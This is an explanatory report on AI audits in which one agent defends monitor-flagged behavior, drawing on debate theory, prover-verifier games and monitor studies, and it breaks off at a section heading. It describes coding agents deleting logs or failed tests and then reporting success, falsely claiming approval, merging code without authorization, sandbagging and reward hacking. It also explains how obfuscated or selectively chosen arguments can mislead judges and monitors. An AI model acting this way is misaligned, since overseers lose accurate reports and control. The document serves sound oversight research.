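# Audits in Which One AI Agent Defends Flagged AI Behavior

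## What a defense in an AI audit does, and the false alarms it is meant to reduce

An audit of an AI system's behavior examines whether something the system did was harmful or misaligned, meaning at odds with what its developers and users wanted. Many audits concern agents, which are language models that edit files, run commands and send messages with little supervision. Agents produce more text than people can read, so another program, called a monitor, usually reads it first and flags actions that look suspicious. Many flags are false alarms, raised because the monitor misread a benign action.

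One proposed remedy for false alarms is to add a defense to the audit, as in a courtroom. One agent, the accuser, argues that the flagged action was harmful, and another, the defense, is assigned to argue that it was benign or misread. A judge, either a person or another model, hears both and gives the verdict. This exact design is mostly a proposal. Researchers have built pieces of it and tested some similar designs, but they have hardly any direct measurements of how a designated defense affects the flags that a monitor raises on AI agents.

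### From flag to verdict

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing build and tidy up the project before a release. About forty commands in, the agent deletes a file called build.log. The monitor reads the transcript, the step-by-step record of what the agent wrote and ran, and flags the deletion on the grounds that the agent has destroyed a record of its own activity.

The accuser now builds a case, and may point out that the log recorded two failed tests, that the agent deleted it straight afterward, and that the agent told the developer in its closing message that every test had passed. The defense searches the same transcript for whatever the accuser left out. It might find that the project's settings list log files as disposable, or that the build tool writes a new log on every run, so the deletion lost nothing. The judge weighs the two accounts and either upholds the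 flag or clears the action. Clearing a deletion that hid failed tests is a miss. If the judge upholds the flag on routine cleanup, the false alarm remains, and an engineer then spends an afternoon on it or suspends an agent that did nothing wrong.

Both sides in this example agree that the agent deleted the file, but they disagree about what the developer asked for, what the log contained, and what the agent reported afterwards. A defense is useful to the judge to the extent that it points to facts like these, because the judge can check a line in a settings file but not an assurance that the agent meant well.

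Similar cases occur in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions for the research organization Transluce. Severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success each appeared in around 2% of sessions. In one session, an agent updating a set of tests deleted one it had failed to convert, noted the removal in its reasoning, and then told the user that the tests were converted. A defense could argue that the agent was removing an old feature, which requires removing some tests. That might explain the deletion, but not why the agent told the user the tests were converted.

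### The benign explanations

The simplest defense is that somebody gave permission. If the instruction is in the transcript, the judge can check it. The agent's own claim of permission is weaker evidence, since the severe cases Zhang collected include agents that falsely claimed approval from a reviewing agent and agents that merged code into a project's main branch without authorization.

Instructions like "tidy up" also leave room for interpretation. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, encountered this problem when it assembled *MALT* (2025), a dataset of 10,919 agent transcripts on software and research tasks. The dataset labels brute-forced solutions, among other behaviors, and one example is an agent that proposes to recover part of a cipher's key by trying all the possibilities for 16 bits. This is a shortcut if the task was meant to test skill at breaking ciphers, but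 if the task only asked for the key, trying some 65,000 values is a sensible way to get it.

The claim of an honest mistake is harder to settle because it concerns intent. *Misalignment classifiers*, an essay on why such monitors are difficult to evaluate, describes two agents that fail the same test of dangerous capabilities, one by mistake and the other by sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. On this view, whether misalignment is intentional depends on the agent as well as the transcript, so the transcript alone may not reveal it. METR similarly warns that models may act in ways that fit some of its labels "for entirely benign reasons".

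Finally, a defense can argue that the monitor lacked context, but the missing context does not always favor the accused. In one of the METR transcripts, an agent gives up on training a classifier to 90% accuracy and blames repeated timeouts. On its own, this looks like an honest report of a technical limit. But the agent had used only 50.2% of its allowance of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and other models and people had completed the same task, so a defense that asked for the full record would have strengthened the accusation.

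### Who makes the case

In an audit, the benign explanation can come from a separate agent assigned to give it, from the audited system itself, or from a reviewer free to take either side. Evidence about one arrangement does not necessarily apply to the others.

An agent assigned to argue that flagged behavior is benign is a defense in the full sense. *CourtGuard* (2026) uses such an agent to defend chatbot replies. The prompt gives a model the attacker's latest argument and instructs it to show that the reply complies with a given legal framework. The agent always makes the benign case, however persuasive the accusation, but it argues just as diligently when that case is false. Debate, a procedure in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge who may be weaker than they are, has the same drawback but ensures that each side is opposed.

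The audited system may have information about its own action that no outsider can reconstruct. But if the system deceived its user, its explanation to the auditor may continue the deception, and even a sincere explanation can bias the auditor toward the system's point of view. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an experiment that tested whether one AI system can make another audit it less independently just by explaining its point of view.

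A reviewer without an assigned side has to consider both the guilty and the innocent explanation. In the automated audits in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), each sub-auditor, a model with one suspected flaw to investigate, had to state the probability that the flaw was deliberate sabotage and the probability that it was an honest choice or a bug. The Transluce team used something closer to a defense in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, prompting OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to act as a skeptical verifier of cases that a first pass had flagged as severe.

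An AI reviewer that is free to take either side may still favor one. When METR investigated a 2026 hacking incident involving a swarm of AI agents, it used models to go through about 1,300 transcripts. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) quotes METR's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reviewing. A reviewer that does this already acts as a defense without being assigned that role.

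### How many flags are false

The case for adding a defense depends on how many false alarms audits produce, and the audit study by Shenoy and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, shows how large that number can get. The study tested whether auditors can tell when someone has deliberately corrupted AI safety research. A human researcher, standing in for a misaligned AI, carried out ten new experiments honestly. Then, knowing the results, the researcher repeated nine of them (three of these twice), trying to reach a different main conclusion without getting caught. This produced ten benign transcripts and twelve sabotaged ones.

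Much of the sabotage looked like mediocre research. One experiment was about planting a hidden behavior in a model through its training data. The honest run had found a version of the attack that worked, but the sabotaged run never tried that version and reported that filtering the data defeats the attack.

Twenty-five auditors performed 104 audits, each with 90 minutes of active work on one transcript. They had the final report, the code, the logs and two audits written by an AI model. They could use AI assistants and rerun experiments with no limit on computing. They also had written instructions to excuse mistakes that the researcher had caught and corrected, messy code, known failures of the logging system, and reasonable errors that left the main conclusion intact. They therefore had much of what a defense would argue before they began.

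It did not help the auditors much. The median probability of sabotage they assigned was 54% for sabotaged transcripts and 40% for benign ones. In a random pair of one sabotaged and one benign transcript, the sabotaged one received the higher probability about 59% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, which is within the range of uncertainty. If a probability of 54% or more counts as a flag, auditors flagged 28 of 55 audits of sabotaged work (51%) and 15 of 49 audits of benign work (31%).

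Sabotage is hard to identify partly because finding a flaw does not show that anyone planted it. In one sabotaged transcript, an auditor correctly identified the planted flaw but still put the probability of sabotage below 50%. Honest research also contains errors, dead ends and questionable choices, and Shenoy and colleagues say that telling these apart from sabotage is one of the main challenges for auditors.

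An error rate of 31% sounds tolerable until one considers how rare sabotage is likely to be. In the study roughly half the transcripts were sabotaged. Take instead 10,000 audits and a base rate of 1%, so that 100 of the audited projects are sabotaged and 9,900 are benign. At the same rates, auditors catch 51 of the 100. They also flag 31% of the 9,900, which is about 3,069 false alarms. Precision, the share of flags that are true, is 51 out of 3,120, or 1.6%. In general, for a base rate p, a catch rate t and a false-alarm rate f,

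precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

At a base rate of 50%, the same auditors would have a precision of about 62% with no change in their skill.

Shenoy and colleagues make the same calculation with a cut-off of 50% and get about 55 true and 3,435 false alarms, again a precision of 1.6%. They present it as an illustration. Their auditors knew that half the transcripts were sabotaged, and people who expected one in a hundred would presumably flag fewer. Still, if a second reviewer spent another 90 minutes on each of the 3,120 flags, the work would take 4,680 hours, nearly all of it on innocent projects.

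Better monitors on easier material reduce false alarms but don't eliminate them. On its labeled transcripts, METR found that the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of bad behavior while flagging 5% of benign runs. The bad behavior was mostly reward hacking (getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the intended task) and sandbagging. Hall and Thompson reran the tests with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. In the example with 10,000 cases and a base rate of 1%, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful cases and flags 5% of benign ones would catch 90 of the 100 harmful cases and raise 495 false alarms. Its precision would be about 15%, with more than five false alarms for every true one.

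That probably makes the monitors look better than they are, since many of METR's sandbagging examples came from models instructed to misbehave, and METR says these examples are often obvious. METR concludes that such monitors can be useful where people can review some false positives by hand. Hall and Thompson consider them extremely useful for estimating how common bad behavior is, but unsuitable where it is very important to catch nearly every instance. A defense is one attempt to provide review capacity where people lack it.

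False alarms can also come from how an auditor is trained. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes training models to investigate other models, with rewards for good investigations. In early versions, the reward depended on how concerning the findings looked or on whether the auditor detected a planted behavior. The auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established. Rosu and Wang changed the reward so that a judge compared pairs of investigations, but they also had to include targets with nothing wrong with them to keep false positives low. An accuser whose success is measured by convictions is under similar pressure, which is an argument for giving it an opponent. The result also suggests a simpler remedy, since training on innocent cases requires no defense.

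### When a defense separates true alarms from false ones

A fall in the number of false alarms is weak evidence that a defense can tell false alarms from true ones, because any defense that sometimes succeeds will clear some flags. Suppose there are F false alarms and T true alarms, and the defense clears a share a of the false ones and a share b of the true ones. Then (1 − a)F false alarms and (1 − b)T true alarms remain. The ratio of true to false alarms changes by a factor of (1 − b)/(1 − a), so it rises only if a is greater than b.

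Of the 51 true and 3,069 false alarms, a defense with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 leaves about 46 true and 307 false. Precision rises from 1.6% to about 13%, but the defense clears five saboteurs that the auditors had caught. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.9, reviewers also have far fewer alarms to check, but only five of the true alarms remain and precision is still 1.6%. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, precision rises to nearly 8%, but half of the sabotage that the auditors had caught is cleared. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed case does, and missed sabotage of safety research could do a great deal. To reach a precision of 50% while keeping b at 0.1, a defense would have to clear about 98.5% of the false alarms.

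A defense can pass this test without contributing any insight if it only makes the judge demand more proof before upholding a flag. This threshold shift reduces false alarms because the judge clears more actions, both harmful and benign. The counts that Shenoy and colleagues report at different cut-offs show the same shift with no defense present. The last column converts the counts to a base rate of 1%.

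| Probability needed for a flag | Sabotaged work flagged (of 55 audits) | Benign work flagged (of 49 audits) | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45 | 36 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 30 | 17 | 1.6% |
| 54% | 28 | 15 | 1.7% |
| 70% | 12 | 10 | 1.1% |

(The exact counts give 1.7% at the 54% cut-off, where the rounded rates above gave 1.6%.) Raising the cut-off from 30% to 54% clears 21 of 36 false alarms and 17 of 45 true ones. In the test's terms, a is 58% and b is 38%, so a exceeds b even though no one has argued a defense. Raising the cut-off again, to 70%, clears 5 of the 15 remaining false alarms and 16 of the 28 remaining true ones, and precision drops.

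A defense therefore has to do better than the stricter threshold as well as satisfy the inequality. The fair comparison is with a judge who hears no defense and uses a threshold high enough to lose the same number of true alarms. The defense has added information if it clears more false alarms than that judge does, but if it clears the same number, the audit could have got the same result by raising the threshold.

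Of the two quantities, b is much harder to measure because true alarms are scarce. METR's collection of nearly 11,000 transcripts contains only 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking. If a defense cleared one of 14 true alarms, the observed b would be 7%, but the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 31%.

### Reward hacking and honest failure

*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) directly examines the confusion that a defense should clear up, between an agent that cheats and one that makes honest mistakes. Its main comparison includes 14 exploit attempts. An AI agent had to reconcile customer orders with delivery records, and it could see a score, which was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could cheat by dropping an unfinished order from the list or by marking an order complete without the supporting records. An agent that got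 some quantities wrong and marked everything complete in good faith could end up with the same score and the same number of correct orders as one that cheated.

Kezendirane labeled each episode by replaying it and then undoing the suspicious move. If the score fell once the dropped orders were back on the list, the move had inflated it. After an honest failure there was no such move to undo, and the score did not change. In an audit, both the defense and the accuser could offer this kind of check as evidence.

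Sixty episodes yielded 14 exploit attempts and 35 honest failures. The monitor was a small model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. One prompt defined two forbidden actions and listed the honest mistakes that do not count as manipulation, such as wrong quantities, forgotten orders and running out of steps. With this prompt, the monitor caught 13 of the 14 attempts but also flagged 20 of the 35 honest failures. Another prompt had the monitor judge separately whether the agent had finished the task and whether it had manipulated the score. With that prompt, the monitor flagged no honest failures, so its precision in this sample was perfect, but it caught only four attempts. The change removed all of the false alarms (a = 100%) and nine of the 13 catches (b = 69%).

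Replacing the model worked better than rewording the prompt. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, given the same input as the small monitor under that second prompt, caught nine of the 14 attempts and flagged one of the 35 honest failures. With a plainer version of the evidence, it caught 11 attempts and flagged three honest failures. A check with two fixed rules, one for each known form of cheating, caught all 14 with one false alarm. Anyone proposing a defense should compare it with these alternatives, although these results come from one artificial task and few exploits.

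The experiment also tested the idea that false alarms come from missing context. Kezendirane added to the first prompt a list of exactly how each action had changed the state of the orders. The small monitor's catches rose from 10 to 13, but its false alarms on honest failures rose from 10 to 20. Gemini's false alarms did not rise. In a later study with a different agent, the small monitor under that prompt flagged 77 of 162 honest failures and 39 of 113 honest successes. When a monitor flags about a third of the work that agents did correctly, there may be no particular misunderstanding for a defense to correct.

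In the other result, the agent cheated in a way that no prompt mentioned. It added orders from outside the task and completed them, which raised the share of orders completed. Kezendirane scripted 25 such episodes as a replication. Gemini flagged none of them under any prompt, even though 82 of its 100 explanations mentioned the extra work. In the earlier trials, it had typically described the agent's conduct accurately but classified it as incomplete work, which is the benign reading a defense would offer. The small monitor, working from the full log, flagged all 25 episodes and none of 25 honest look-alikes. But all of its explanations wrongly accused the agent of removing required orders from the list. A defense could truthfully refute that accusation in one sentence by citing the log, and a judge who ruled only on the accusation would then clear a real exploit.

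## The theory: debate, prover-verifier games and opposed advocates

Hearing two opposed sides can help a judge who could not decide alone whether a flag is justified, because checking a disputed fact is easier than finding it. In the example of the deleted log, once the defense points to the build tool, the judge can look there without reading the rest of the transcript.

Computer scientists have turned this intuition into theorems about what a weak judge can learn from strong opponents. Economists have a separate argument about who has a reason to look for evidence. Both rest on assumptions that an audit may not meet.

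### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge directly. Two agents receive the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one agent wins the other loses, so neither gains by letting a false statement pass. (If both could win at once, they might collude.)

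Each exchange in a debate narrows the dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about a large change to a program, between the agent that wrote the code and an agent reviewing it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The author traces the function step by step and gets the right value. The reviewer then disputes a step that calls a library, the author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version of the library. The judge then only has to look up a version number, without reading the rest of the code.

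The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose the agents can see a photograph and the judge cannot. One agent says it shows a cat and points out the cat's green eye. An opponent who insists it shows a dog has to explain the green patch, and might call it a blade of grass. The honest agent can then ask why there is no green above or below it. The liar has to keep inventing answers, while the honest agent can describe the picture. Whether lying is harder depends on the agents, the judge and the subject, and Irving and colleagues leave that question to experiments.

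In their own small experiment, two programs argued over a handwritten digit before a judge that saw only the six pixels they chose to reveal. The honest side won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but 74.4% when any mistake by the judge counted as a win for the liar. By analogy, this suggests that an audit should make the defense commit to one account of what the agent was doing before the accuser replies.

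The mathematical result replaces the human judge with a simple program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. This is the usual standard for practical computation. Alone, such a judge can answer only easy questions. If one agent may submit evidence, the judge can settle any question in the class NP, where a "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check. If two agents argue in turn and both play perfectly, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the work takes exponential time.

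Counting prime numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, gives the wrong total for the number of primes below a billion. She must then give a count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob, her opponent, says which. Alice splits that half again, and after about 30 rounds the dispute concerns a single number. The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up correctly and test that one number for primality.

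But Bob has to know which half contains the error, and he can only find out by counting the primes himself. The theorem assumes both agents have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy because they do not expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### Obfuscated arguments

Debate can fail when one debater knows that the other is wrong but cannot find the error. Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after testing debate with human debaters and judges, partly on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was flawed, though neither could find the flaw. One way to do this is to choose a related claim that has about an even chance of being true if the debater's answer is wrong, argue that it is true and that it supports the answer, and then repeat with other claims. The debater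 ends up with many plausible claims, some of them false, without having to know which.

Their simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of smaller ones. A quick test shows that it has factors, without revealing them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but identifying which one, round after round, would amount to factoring the number, which is so hard that encryption systems rely on its difficulty.

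The judge cannot reject arguments just for being long and intricate, because honest arguments can be too. A dishonest critic can also insist that an honest argument must have a mistake somewhere. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a long argument that one side trusts and the other doubts, and nearly every step the judge checks is correct.

The defense can use the same tactic in an audit of research. Suppose an agent reports a result that the accuser has good reason to disbelieve, and the defense breaks "the experiment was sound" into 200 claims about data, code and settings. If one claim is false and neither side knows which, a judge who checks ten at random finds it 5% of the time. An accuser can also use the number of claims against an honest defense, by telling the judge that at least one of the 200 must be wrong.

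Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw if the argument were wrong. The argument must be short enough for the search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. They doubted that arguments of either kind could justify many important decisions.

### Protocols that resist obfuscation

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out all her reasoning. In the simplest version, Bob then names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater can win with not much more computation than the task itself requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument.

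The protocol needs an argument that people could check from beginning to end if they had the time, and debaters that can accurately predict how people would judge each step. Because people's judgments vary, the protocol also requires a limit on how errors add up. If the probability of each answer shifts by at most ε, the probability of the conclusion may shift by at most Kε, where K should be small. The number of judgments needed grows with K², and the constants in the proof make that number impractical even at K = 1, when the judge has to collect roughly 20 million judgments of the disputed step.

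When an audit covers an agent's actions, it is reasonable to ask for a complete written record, since the transcript already exists and people could in principle read all of it. This is less reasonable when the audit covers the agent's motives, which the agent may never have written down.

In the 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues dropped the complete record and changed Bob's job instead. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she is right about the direction, she earns a reward proportional to his error. The debate continues inside that subclaim until it reaches a question a human can answer.

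Suppose Alice has hidden one false subclaim among ten and neither debater can find it. Bob gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten more subclaims in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. Alice scores very little, and Bob defeats an obfuscated argument without finding the flaw.

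This solution makes things harder for honest provers. Bob can place a little doubt on each step of a correct argument, and if the conclusion needs every step, the doubts compound. If twenty independent steps each have a 97% probability of being right, the conclusion has only a 54% probability. An honest prover can therefore count on winning only with a stable argument, and can lose without one even when it is right. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε, for some small number ρ.

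Without the stability condition, a dishonest prover still loses on average over many questions, but the judge may be wrong on a particular one, and Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. An early version of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the main result incorrect. The corrected version is from July 2026.

The designers of an audit can choose whether to risk false alarms or misses by deciding which side plays the prover, but the protocol does not eliminate either error. If the defense must prove that the action was benign, an honest but delicate explanation fails and the false alarm stands. If the accuser must prove harm, a correct but delicate accusation fails and the audit misses the harmful action.

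*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which of them are true. Bob first checks whether a few errors could overturn the argument. If so, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues on that subclaim.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it. Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66, so checking one at random finds an error about a quarter of the time. If she says only 50 papers support it, one error is enough to overturn the claim, and Bob can object that the argument is fragile.

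The measure of fragility, called fractional block sensitivity, is again a number ρ. ρ is 4 when Alice claims two thirds of the papers, and n when a claim needs all n of its parts to be true. Bob's chance of catching a false claim in one run is at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of levels in the debate. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 300 runs give him a 99% chance of catching it. Each run ends in one human judgment, whereas a complete check with 99 subclaims at every level would take 970,299 judgments.

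Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, so Alice gains nothing from hiding the flaw. He only needs to understand the structure of her argument well enough to sample from it. The guarantee holds for every question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. But an honest Alice must have a robust argument available and be able to answer every subclaim in it correctly. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if its only information about human judgment comes from people's answers to questions.

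Some defenses fit this condition better than others. The claim that each of an agent's forty commands was authorized is fragile, because one unauthorized command makes it false, and ρ is 40. Suppose instead that a deletion was harmless for two reasons, each sufficient alone: the project lists logs as disposable, and the build tool rewrites them. That defense still holds if either reason fails, so ρ is 1. A judge can still check forty commands one by one, but checking ten thousand that way would be impractical.

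### What a debater can do while winning honestly

These guarantees all concern the verdict. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) asked what else a debater might accomplish while winning with a correct claim. Suppose a bridge is unsafe and a debater argues that it is. Many sets of true facts would establish this, so a debater who also wants the judge to suspect neglected maintenance can choose facts that suggest it and still win.

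The proof uses the doubly-efficient protocol, in which Alice reports a probability at every step. She shifts each report by a small amount Δ, upward if some hidden fact is true and downward if it is false. As long as Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is about 150 times K, Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the underlying computation supports her claim. But the information about the hidden fact in the judge's record grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until it levels off.

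The proof assumes that every step is uncertain, with a probability between 1% and 99%, that the judge could not already guess the hidden fact, and that an honest opponent tests each report separately. With K = 1, the largest harmless-looking shift, Δ, is 1/2,400, so Δ² times the number of steps reaches one only after about 5.8 million steps. The theorem therefore shows that the channel exists, but not that short debates leak much. The theorem also measures how much information the record contains, which a human judge might never notice.

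As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent add up Alice's deviations over a window of W steps and challenge her if they consistently lean in one direction. The check detects persistent shifts of 1/(d√W) or more, so a 256-step window can detect a shift of 1/(16d). A longer window detects smaller shifts but makes more work for the judge.

A defense in an audit has the same freedom. Several sets of true facts might each be enough to justify acquittal for a deletion, and the defense could present the set that also makes a neighboring folder look uninteresting. The verdict would be correct, but an auditor who later relied on the transcript would be using evidence the defense had selected.

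### Prover-verifier games

Debate theory mostly assumes a fixed judge. A prover-verifier game trains the judge, called the verifier, together with the system that tries to convince it, called the prover. Anil and colleagues proposed such games in 2021 for yes-or-no classification tasks. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) applied the idea to grade-school math problems with known answers.

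One language model writes solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, estimates whether each solution is correct. The first model plays two roles. As the helpful prover, it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and as the sneaky prover, for incorrect solutions that do. A solution that fits the role always earns more than one that doesn't, so the sneaky prover cannot do well by accidentally getting the right answer.

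In each round of training, the verifier first learns from a balanced mixture of solutions by the provers of earlier rounds, labeled correct or incorrect using the answer key. The prover then trains against the new verifier. Real models only approximate the ideal result, which is a helpful prover whose solutions are always correct and always accepted, and a verifier that rejects every incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind can produce.

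The aim was legibility, meaning solutions that people can check. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to get the right answer, people with limited time found its solutions hard to evaluate. Over the rounds of the game, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though training used only a small model as the verifier. They also became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, whose flaws grew more subtle. Training for legibility lowered accuracy to about 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct.

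Developers who use this game can discard the sneaky prover afterward and keep the helpful one. Auditors cannot separate the two when the defense must always argue that the flagged action was benign. Such a defense acts as a helpful prover if the action was benign and a sneaky prover if it was harmful, and nobody knows in advance which is the case.

The judge therefore needs practice on harmful actions that the defender tries hard to excuse. Flags as they arrive would be poor training material, because with only 51 true flags among 3,120, as in the earlier example, a judge could learn to accept every defense and still be right 98.4% of the time. Training on equal numbers of true and false flags prevents this, but it also teaches the judge to expect half of all flags to be true. Developers then have to correct its probabilities for the real share.

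Training also has to continue as the defense improves, and it has to include older defenses so that the judge can still resist them. If people give the final verdict, a more persuasive defense may make them worse at spotting harmful actions, as happened with the sneaky solutions. Math datasets include the correct answers needed for training, but an audit needs cases in which someone planted the harm or otherwise knows what happened.

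A more recent version of the game comes closer to a defense with a fixed position. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) separated solving a problem from explaining the solution. A solver produces an answer, and a translator has to write a checkable argument for it, whether the answer is right or wrong. On 1,024 math problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time, and accuracy was almost unchanged after translation, at 56.9%. A single prover they trained to do both jobs was right 22.3% of the time. They did not test whether people found the arguments easier to check.

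When the solver is wrong, the translator is like a defense lawyer with a guilty client, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that both of its roles then consist of tricking the verifier. To account for this, their training reward depends on whether the solver's answer is correct. When the translator writes an argument that convinces the verifier better than its other attempts do, it gains reward if the answer is correct and loses reward if the answer is wrong. This reversal is incomplete because an argument less convincing than average receives a flat penalty either way.

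Developers could train a defense with a similar rule on cases where they know whether the action was harmful. The defense would learn to argue harder for benign actions than for harmful ones, so a stronger argument would be evidence that an action was benign. This works only if the defense can tell the two apart, and a defense that can do so reliably might be more useful to the audit if it reported its own assessment.

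### The economists' case for two advocates

An audit could instead ask one neutral investigator to look for evidence on both sides. The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explained in "Advocates" (1999) why this can fail. In their argument, the investigator's pay depends on the decision, because nobody can directly observe how hard the investigator searched. Evidence for one side changes the decision, but evidence for both sides cancels out and leads to the same decision as finding nothing.

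Suppose that a flag stays open unless the evidence points one way. A search for signs of harm takes one unit of effort, as does a search for a benign explanation, and each independently succeeds 40% of the time. A lone investigator receives a reward R whenever the evidence closes the flag. One search closes it 40% of the time. Two searches close it when exactly one succeeds, or 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the time. The second search adds only eight percentage points, so R must be at least 1/0.08 = 12.5 units to make it worthwhile. At that minimum, the investigator receives an average of six units for two units of effort.

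If an accuser and a defender split the searches, and each is rewarded only when the decision goes its way, neither can win without searching. An advocate wins when its search succeeds and its opponent's fails, which happens 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time. A reward of about 4.2 units is enough to make up for the effort, and the two advocates together earn two units on average for the same two units of work.

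The difference grows when evidence is easier to find. If each search succeeds with probability x, the lone investigator's second search changes the chance of a reward by x(1 − 2x), which is negative once x exceeds one half. No reward, however large, will then make the investigator do both searches. At x = 0.6, for example, one search closes the flag 60% of the time and two searches close it only 48% of the time. An investigator who has already found evidence of harm has even less reason to continue, because finding a benign explanation would cancel that evidence, whereas the defense still has reason to look for one.

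Training rewards can give AI agents the same incentives as wages. An agent rewarded for closing cases may stop at the first piece of evidence, even if it has no preference for either side. Unlike the employer in this model, AI developers can plant harmful and benign cases and reward a single investigator for the right answer. They can also compare the quality of whole investigations, as Rosu and Wang did. The argument for two advocates is strongest where developers can do neither and must base rewards on the verdict alone.

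Each advocate gains by hiding evidence that helps the other side, so the judge depends on the opponent to find it independently. For example, if the defense discovers that the agent read the log before deleting it, the judge will learn this only if the accuser discovers it too.

### Where an audit departs from the models

In the debate procedure designed by Irving and colleagues, the agents choose what to argue for, and both may give the same answer. The researchers consider this an advantage over legal argument, because the procedure does not explicitly train any agent to deceive. An audit that assigns the defense its side gives up that advantage. The complexity theorem still holds when sides are assigned, because under perfect play the true side wins regardless of who argues it. But in training, the defense learns to mislead the judge whenever the flagged action was harmful. Letting the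 defense concede would not solve this unless the reward also changed, because a defense that loses whenever it concedes has no reason to concede.

Evidence is also distributed unevenly in an audit. The theorems generally let both debaters work from the same question and sources, and they need a judge who can verify what the debaters finally show. Irving and colleagues note that debating how a coin landed is not useful if the coin stays hidden. In an audit, the agent under investigation wrote much of the record, and it may be that neither side can verify that agent's account of why it acted.

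Benign actions may leave little evidence of their innocence, which affects how a judge should treat a defense that finds nothing. Suppose that a flagged action is as likely to be benign as harmful, and that only benign actions ever leave a document explaining them. If 90% of benign actions leave one and the defense finds none, the probability that the action was benign falls from 50% to 9%. If only 20% leave one, it falls to 44%. A judge who treats the lack of a document as proof of harm would be mostly right in the first case but would uphold many false alarms in the second.

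The hardest difference concerns intent. Each protocol eventually reaches a question that the judge can answer, such as whether a number is prime or which version of a library is running. Whether an agent deleted a log to conceal failed tests may not reduce to such a question. The doubly-efficient protocol allows for disagreement among human raters, but it then establishes only how many of them would call the deletion deceptive. Barnes and Christiano also point out that debate is suited to step-by-step reasoning and has trouble with knowledge that comes from having seen many cases. An experienced auditor's well-founded sense that a transcript looks like sabotage may be knowledge of this kind.

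An audit can fit the theory better by asking what the agent did instead of why. The transcript may show whether the agent opened the log before deleting it, and it will show what the agent told the developer about the tests. Auditors who agree on both points can still disagree about whether the agent meant to deceive anyone.

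## Mock trials of flagged code and flagged chatbot replies

Intent matters less when the flagged item is code or a chatbot's reply. A function that lets an attacker read protected memory is vulnerable whatever its author meant, and a reply can be checked against a written policy, although people disagree about some cases. Researchers have staged mock trials of both, with language models as accuser, defense and judge. The test items were labeled, so readers can calculate from the published results how many correct flags the defense got dismissed along with the false ones.

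### How VulTrial tries a function

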